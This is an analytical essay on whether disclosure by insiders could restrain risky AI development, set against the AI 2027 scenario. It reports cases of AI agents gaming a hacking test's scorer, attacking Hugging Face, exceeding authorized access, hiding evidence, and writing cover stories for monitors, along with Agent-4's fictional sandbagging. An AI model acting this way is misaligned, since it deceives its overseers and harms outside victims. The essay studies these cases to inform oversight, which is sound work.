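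If the inspector general finds a complaint not credible or fails to pass it on, the person who made it can go to the intelligence committees directly. They must first notify the agency's head and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets. They can't ask a court to review how the agency handles any of this. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* proposes letting them approach any congressional committee responsible for the subject. For AI, those committees could include members who know more about the technology.

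A complaint from May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, stalled at this point. The acting inspector general concluded in June that one allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the other. According to KRDO, her office then asked at least monthly for the instructions the whistleblower needed, and her successor heard that the delay was partly due to "complexity in the classification." The complaint reached eight congressional leaders in February 2026, heavily redacted. In *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, protested that Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege to withhold the intelligence report behind the complaint, and that the whistleblower still had no instructions. Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint,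 Klepper (2026) reports in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. Whether or not the delays had innocent explanations, the complaint took about nine months to reach Congress, which is as long as the time between Agent-2 and the leak of the memo about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

The 1998 procedure did not protect anyone from retaliation. Employees gained protection by presidential directive in 2012 and by statute in 2014. Contractors gained it in 2018, nearly five years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, cited its absence as a reason for going to the press. The protection now covers reports to supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees. People must reasonably believe that they have evidence of a breach of law, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. The protection does not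 cover policy disputes or disclosures to journalists.

The remedies are weak. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, but under the 2012 directive the agency only had to consider the panel's advice. The 2014 statute gives them no right to sue over the clearance. The agency can also win by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the same action anyway, a lower standard of proof than SB 53 sets for companies.

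### One researcher's report

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the project, and a researcher at one of its contractors has the noise-test results for a model like Agent-4. Her manager thinks the results have an innocent explanation. She can lawfully give them to the inspector general, who then needs someone to interpret them. Almost everyone with the expertise and clearance to do that works on the project, and may rely on the suspect model to interpret the results.

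The inspector general must also decide whether this is an urgent concern. The legal definition includes a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Project leaders could reply that training an AI isn't an intelligence activity, and that the researcher simply disagrees with them about how much risk to accept. The researcher might do better to show that the project deliberately withheld the results from Congress, because withholding an important fact about an intelligence activity is itself an urgent concern.

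Even if the inspector general agrees with the whistleblower, the report next goes to the head of the agency running the project. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but Justice Department lawyers argued that it did not concern an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress on time. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what is urgent, but they may still face consequences for the decision later. ODNI's 2026 statement *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* attacked the inspector general in the Ukraine case for relying on second-hand evidence, and much of a whistleblower's evidence in a compartmented AI project would also be second-hand.

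If every official meets the deadlines, a few legislators learn about the model after 21 days. They can hold closed hearings, press the president and threaten the project's funding, but they can't easily ask outside scientists whether the researcher is right. The president may also have already approved the work she is complaining about. The model keeps running while officials consider the complaint because the procedure doesn't require the project to pause, which seems a worse flaw than any single delay.

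A researcher on a project outside the intelligence community, perhaps at the Department of Energy, would use different channels. A 2013 law protects many federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, but such a danger could be hard to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists.

### Building disclosure into the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose a design for a government project that would depend less on one person's courage. It takes no position on whether governments should create such a project.

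Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors on a regular schedule, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. She would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for a pause. The researcher with the noise tests would then be filing a required report instead of accusing her superiors. But a list of abilities could easily miss a model that hides its goals, so the project would also need people who could report things that weren't on the list.

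For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, the date of the most detailed public account, any government official could write a CRITIC message. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write them too. Such a system would get warnings to the president quickly, but the president could still ignore them.

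Less urgent disagreements would go through a dissent channel that had to resolve a complaint, not just record it. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. Employees could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and they could appeal. It is unclear whether whistleblower laws protect people who use dissent channels, so she wants Congress to make that protection explicit. She also favors a special inspector general with technical expertise, since ordinary auditors would struggle to judge the project's safety work.

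She borrows a change to the legal standard from another proposal. The researcher would need only a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, rather than having to show a "substantial and specific danger." This standard suits odd test results much better, but it is very broad, because someone could reasonably believe that publishing the model's entire training method would reduce that chance. It seems safest as a standard for reports to cleared officials.

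Her most important proposal is a board with authority from Congress to approve or forbid the training and internal use of new models. Its members would be civilian experts with the power to decide, whereas the government was free to reject the recommendations of the scientists who advised on the use of the first atomic bombs. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe. Any member of the technical staff could also briefly halt a training run, and restarting it after a longer pause could require a supermajority too.

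The 6–4 vote in the race ending of *AI 2027* would not have been enough to resume if researchers had already paused Agent-4 and the board needed a two-thirds majority. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as with nuclear safety boards. This is the weak point, because a president who wanted to race could look for experts who agreed.

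### Spies, saboteurs and dissenters

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause. She would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour, or by letting staff request a pause but not order one. Security officers have a similar problem with disclosure, because a spy and a whistleblower may both copy files they don't need for their work.

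*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models as possible insider threats, and describes how the US government handles human ones. The government continuously vets cleared staff, monitors their activity on classified networks, and tries to intervene when it thinks someone is heading toward a harmful act. Harm can count as an insider threat even if the insider means well. The paper's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who secretly worked for an adversary state, and Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who sent classified files to online news outlets.

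A security officer has good reason to treat leaks to the press like espionage, since foreign governments can read whatever is published. But monitoring designed to catch both could also expose a researcher preparing a lawful complaint, because she would be reading results outside her usual tasks, saving copies and perhaps arguing with her managers. If the project restricted her access as a precaution, she might lose the evidence before reaching the inspector general, even if nobody intended to silence her.

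AI companies have adopted some of the same practices. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, and that while it was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. OpenBrain goes further by removing safety sympathizers.

AI companies do face a real threat from spies. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese firms. A stolen model could let a rival catch up with the leader, so a company that did nothing to prevent theft by insiders could make an AI takeover more likely.

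Some protections against theft hardly affect whistleblowers. At the limit of one megabyte per second in *AI 2040*, one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to leave a datacenter, but a one-megabyte memo would take one second. Projects could therefore guard the weights very strictly while letting staff read one another's safety results. They could also have the inspector general, rather than managers, review any security case against someone who had recently filed a complaint.

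Pistillo and colleagues also count whistleblowing by AI models as an insider risk, and want systems that monitor models and block it. In a classified project, those systems should still allow internal warnings, such as Agent-3's warning about Agent-4.

### How far governments had moved by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to be running a centralized AGI project. In the United States, private companies still developed the most capable models. In October, Ackerman (2026) called for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed one.

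The government was nevertheless becoming more involved. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Under September's voluntary accord with the White House, developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and several committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal science program, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, a smaller change than it sounded because the office's existing programs continued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

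In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it is not a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how the government learns of AI incidents, so it could improve the channels for warnings. But its head, Jay Clayton, is responsible for keeping America ahead in AI, and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." As Gabbard's successor as Director of National Intelligence, he is also responsible for passing certain whistleblower complaints to Congress.

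Some of the companies' results were already partly secret. On December 2, three federal agencies, including the NSA, announced that American developers had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not identify the affected systems. Withholding these details is sensible, since criminals could use them, but it also means that a private company's employees could hold national security secrets without having joined a government project.

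## Warnings by AI company staff and what followed

By December 2026, employees of AI companies had been warning the public about their work for more than two years. Their warnings are the closest thing to a real test of the leak in *AI 2027*. Judging whether a warning led to any restraint requires knowing what people learned from it, who responded, what changed, and whether the change would have happened anyway. The last is the hardest to judge because several of the warnings came when the companies already had other reasons to be careful.

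### Two resignations in 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Outsiders had suspected something like this, and now a person whose job was to keep future AI under control had said it publicly. OpenAI disbanded the team. About two weeks later, according to VentureBeat, it formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors and announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee may well have been a response to Leike, but OpenAI began the training without waiting for the committee's advice.

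Kokotajlo's resignation had a clearer effect. He announced it in April 2024 on the forum LessWrong. In a comment on May 11, he said that the shares he had risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement were about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox's investigation followed six days later, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. More than 500 people may have signed agreements that forbade them even to mention the terms. If everyone had signed, the public would probably not have learned about the agreements.

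### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and a current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

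The signatories warned of harms ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, which they noted AI companies had already acknowledged as risks. The new information was that insiders felt that confidentiality agreements kept them from explaining their concerns to the public. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism. It would create an anonymous way to report concerns to its board, regulators and independent experts. It would support open criticism by its staff, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

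OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. She also mentioned an anonymous hotline for employees and the new safety committee, both of which predated the letter. Google did not comment. Daniel Ziegler, who signed the letter, responded that it was hard for outsiders to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

Some of the changes people associate with the letter also began before it. OpenAI had promised in May to drop its non-disparagement terms. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements on June 1, three days before the letter came out. The letter is more likely to have prompted OpenAI to publish its policy on raising concerns, which it did that October. But OpenAI said it had long had the policy, and by then insiders had also complained to the SEC and five senators had written to Altman.

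The letter had more visible effects on legislation. William Saunders, another signatory, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements in August 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May, so the events at OpenAI probably did much to prompt his bill. AIWI also counts SB 53 and a Michigan bill among the results. But when the letter appeared, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, which also had whistleblower provisions, so the state might well have protected AI whistleblowers without the letter.

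Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic at the time that open letters from employees achieve little without public support. She thought big technology companies were very unlikely to accept such terms and enforce them. She was roughly right about most of the industry. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

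None of this slowed the development of AI. At most, the letter made it somewhat safer for the next employee to speak.

### From one resignation to 1,386 signatures

The warnings of 2026 were mostly about AI itself. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, writing in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. He described no particular failure at the company, so regulators had nothing in the letter to investigate. Alex Turner, known for his research on why AI systems might seek power, also issued a warning in the summer.

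"Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to pace AI development, appeared on July 28, in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. It eventually had 1,386 signatures, more than a hundred times as many as the 2024 letter. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while working at OpenAI, guessed that this was about 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The letter disclosed no incident, but with so many signatures, outsiders could no longer assume that the worried employees were a handful of dissidents.

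In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that there was some chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. Coxon left the company that month with a similar warning. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognize tests would make them seem aligned even when they weren't.

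Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," on September 12 calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. The title nearly repeats the name of the July letter, so the letter's signatories may have influenced at least the essay's wording. But the companies had spent the summer dealing with attacks by their own agents, which would have worried executives even without the letter. The policy that followed was the voluntary White House accord.

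David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where planning is slow and layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company had shelved a new version of Astra earlier that week after the model failed safety tests. OpenAI was already holding back a product when Robinson went public, though he might reply that careful planning would have caught the problems sooner.

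### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI reacted much more strongly when it suspected a leak of technical information. An article in September said that Astra used a design that improved its performance while showing humans less of its reasoning. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source. Its security team asked Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three on October 1.

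OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they also told The Wall Street Journal they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but it gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

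Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29. They asked him to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. Their party was still in the minority, so they could not make him answer. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. But it had promised outside evaluators before the dispute, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

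Of everything that happened to AI company staff in these years, the dismissals are the strongest evidence that disclosure leads to secrecy. After a single article about Astra's design, OpenAI inspected employees' phones and lost three people who had been pressing for more outside scrutiny. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring models through their written reasoning, and Astra's design was said to make such monitoring harder. But OpenAI may simply be strict about leaks at all times. In 2024, when there was far less public alarm, it fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

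### The Axios report

The nearest real parallel to the OpenBrain leak is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on November 24, 2026. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models were safe to release. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

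Some of this was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. Readers mainly learned how widespread the alarm was and that staff were debating whether to release or even train further models. Many staff also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. As in *AI 2027*, the headline was more definite than the evidence, calling the models "too powerful to ever release" although some of the sources thought the problem was fixable.

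One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little to prevent an AI takeover that begins during internal deployment, and it would leave outsiders knowing even less about the models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios in reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

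Several senators responded by the next day, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners in the companies immediately. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the issue until next year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up, and Bernie Sanders demanded a pause. In the House, Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. All five were Democrats or caucused with them, and the party would not control Congress until January.

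On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. He confirmed part of the Axios report, saying that Anthropic had postponed a release and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

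The leak probably did not cause the restraint that seemed to follow it within a week. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Axios about a pretraining delay before the story came out, and this was probably the same delay. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* points out that the elections had also made a safety law more likely. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The essays appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, so their date may not have been a reaction to Axios. The most plausible effect of the report is that Amodei felt he had to say more in public about what his company had already decided.

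His proposals also fit the models of racing. He imposed a 14-day wait on Anthropic but asked Congress to impose a 60- to 90-day wait on every developer. He wrote that six weeks was already a very substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that large companies could afford to follow and small ones couldn't.

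By early December there was no new law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, noted that there had been no real enforcement either in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Sanders repeated his demand for a pause in a Senate speech on December 2. The day before, Amazon had introduced Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone could download and modify. Amazon must have been preparing it for months, so the launch was not a reaction to the news, but the company went ahead despite it.

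Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties that planned to examine the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The caucus and the revision could easily have come about without the Axios report. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

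### Judgments without documents

Nearly everyone in these cases offered a judgment rather than documents. Outsiders can't check a judgment, and a company can respond with its own, as OpenAI did when it said it was proud of its safety record. The Axios report has the same problem. A scientist who reads that a model wrote a cover story can't tell how often this happened, how researchers recognized it, or whether the test had encouraged it.

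The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements went differently because reporters had the documents. Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could take back departing employees' equity, but Vox then published evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. He could not dismiss that evidence as a difference of opinion, although OpenAI also lost little by giving up the clause.

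People usually offer only judgments because they aren't free to share more. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders suggests a way to share more without helping competitors. He separates trade secrets, which another organization could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Under this distinction, an employee could reveal the results of the noise tests on Agent-4 without revealing how to build it.

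This distinction fails for Astra's reported design. Anyone worried about hidden goals would want to know that a model no longer writes out most of its reasoning, but the design that makes this possible would interest competitors. Anthropic withheld the same kind of information when it gave METR access similar to an employee's, excluding model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

Nobody had yet given the public an internal memo with test results that suggested a model was scheming. The disappointing outcomes of these warnings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the hope that disclosure would help.

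### Publicity, self-selection and disagreement

Skeptics often treat warnings about AI as advertising that makes the product sound powerful, which explains the statements of executives better than those of their staff. Wright reports that critics consider Anthropic's concern for safety a facade for its ambition to dominate the market, and the company had gone public shortly before the Axios story. But employees who tell a reporter that their bosses care too much about profit do not help sales. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning the story appeared, but they rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced his delay, so investors may not have been reacting to safety news in either case.

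Some employees also lost something by speaking, or were prepared to. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, which is hard to explain as publicity for OpenAI. The anonymous sources in Axios risked less. Leike, Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic, which fits better with thinking OpenAI was unusually careless than with thinking nobody should be building such systems.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. If Wang's guess is right, frontier companies employed roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. If 1% of 15,000 employees would expect disaster whatever the evidence, those 150 people could supply one alarming resignation a week for almost three years. A steady series of resignations is therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. The 1,386 signatures are better evidence, but the roughly 90% of employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared for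 their jobs or never read it.

Selection could also hide concern, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to these companies, and those who stay usually own shares. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to change in June 2026 because of what they saw in internal tests. This would suggest new evidence was persuading people who had not been worried before, though he was describing only his own acquaintances. The public would learn more from an anonymous survey of all staff than from another open letter.

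Employees also disagree with one another, so an official can easily find a reassuring expert. But the disagreement in the Axios report is narrower than it seems. Some sources thought researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted to stop training because they doubted this. According to Mills, no one had found a way yet.

### Cases and outcomes

| Warning | What was new | What followed | Would it have happened anyway? |
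|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | A leader of Superalignment said his team lacked computing power | OpenAI disbanded the team and formed a safety committee | The committee, perhaps not |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, spring 2024 | The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms | Probably not soon |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Insiders felt unable to explain their concerns | OpenAI published its policy; legislators proposed and passed protections | Partly, since California was already considering a bill |
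| Sharma, Turner, Coxon and Robinson, 2026 | Mostly their own views of the danger | Press attention, but no change clearly due to any of them | Does not apply |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | How many employees wanted a slower pace | Amodei and Altman backed a slower pace; companies signed a voluntary accord | Probably, after the summer's attacks |
| Suspected leak about Astra, September 2026 | A design that showed less of the model's reasoning | OpenAI fired three researchers; House Democrats sent questions | The dismissals, probably not |
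| Axios report, November 2026 | How widespread the alarm was; a debate about ending public releases | Senators demanded action; Amodei confirmed delays; no law by early December | The delays, very probably |

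## Public reports of AI incidents and how companies and governments responded

Employees who warned the public about AI could mostly offer only their own judgment. The incident reports of 2026 included logs and dates, and in the most serious case the victim had its own evidence. These reports show how companies and officials respond when hardly anyone disputes the facts.

### The Hugging Face incident

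On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know who ran the agents or which model they used. It suggested, incorrectly, that the model was either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

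That day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that had broken into its own research systems. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own models.

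OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced it to the message board and decided the evaluation could continue. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt and the tests restarted, and within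 days the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

*AI 2027* mostly leaves out this problem. In its scenario, OpenBrain's alignment researchers understand what they have found, but their executives overrule them. At OpenAI, the people who saw the agents misbehaving and the people who could have stopped the tests apparently never put their information together. No memo about the danger existed in June, so nobody could have leaked one. This supports the view that disclosure fails early, though better internal reporting could fix this particular fault.

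### Six days inside OpenAI

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the analysis and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI did not pay for the work.

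They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. An internal research model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on July 9, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents most often joined to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many also tried to hide the evidence of their cheating, although Greenblatt (2026) writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

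This incident falls between a botched test and the hidden goals of Agent-4. Some agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on, while at least one refused to take part. But those that carried on were pursuing a narrow aim that the test had given them. OpenAI could also explain part of their behavior, because its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken or missing tools, which engineers can at least try to correct. OpenBrain's researchers have no comparable explanation for the results of their noise tests.

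The investigation covered only July 7–13, at OpenAI's request. It did not examine when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behavior, how well its safeguards worked or whether its repairs would be enough. According to OpenAI, the agents kept moving through its internal systems until July 19 and could read 956 secrets stored there. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI for the most embarrassing facts, and to its credit it published quite a few of them.

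A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had asked companies in July to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own inquiries.

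### Victims, reporters and auditors

A victim is much freer than an employee to disclose an attack, because it doesn't need the attacker's permission. OpenAI's own alert led it to the culprit in the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face's announcement probably helped to make the culprit's identity public. No victim announced the takeover of the German wiki, and OpenAI stayed silent about it until Reuters reported it. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, and OpenAI might have felt obliged to reveal it even without the announcement.

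OpenAI was late to tell Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and Google confirmed an incident after a press report. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organizations could talk to a reporter, so a company can't count on keeping such incidents quiet.

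A company could keep an incident secret much more easily if its AI misbehaved only inside the company. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 deliberately does poor alignment research and plans to build a successor disloyal to the company. Neither visibly harms outsiders, so no victims could alert the public until it was too late, and the public would depend on insiders to learn of the problem.

A report about GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to this kind of evidence. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The public learned about a worrying model that had harmed no one, but OpenAI had already made its decision, so the story did not cause the company's restraint. In November OpenAI said that it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety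 criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Government auditors can also make disclosures. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced information useful for planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI replied that the auditors had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Any company that releases models quickly can say this about almost any outside test. The same reply would have been a poor answer to the OpenBrain memo, which concerned the company's newest model.

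### Four halts at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its work four times between July and September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When the public learned of the halt | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service that ran its training environments, July 20 | Agents had compromised its research systems | Afterwards | Some work resumed under tighter controls |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | August 18 | Training resumed, and the largest planned run restarted on August 28 |
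| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from about September 20 | A research model had gained limited internet access | By September 25 | Work resumed on October 1 |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It had not met OpenAI's safety criteria | September 28 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

The first halt was clearly a response to what OpenAI knew privately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut the service down on the day it understood what had happened, one day before it told the public. The third halt also seems to have begun before any announcement. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days, and counting back from October 1 puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident.

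The August pause is harder to judge. By then the whole industry knew about the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI had an obvious interest in being seen to slow down. But it also had a reason that outsiders couldn't have known. On August 7, it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Both reasons probably mattered, and no public evidence shows how much of the pause would have happened without the press coverage.

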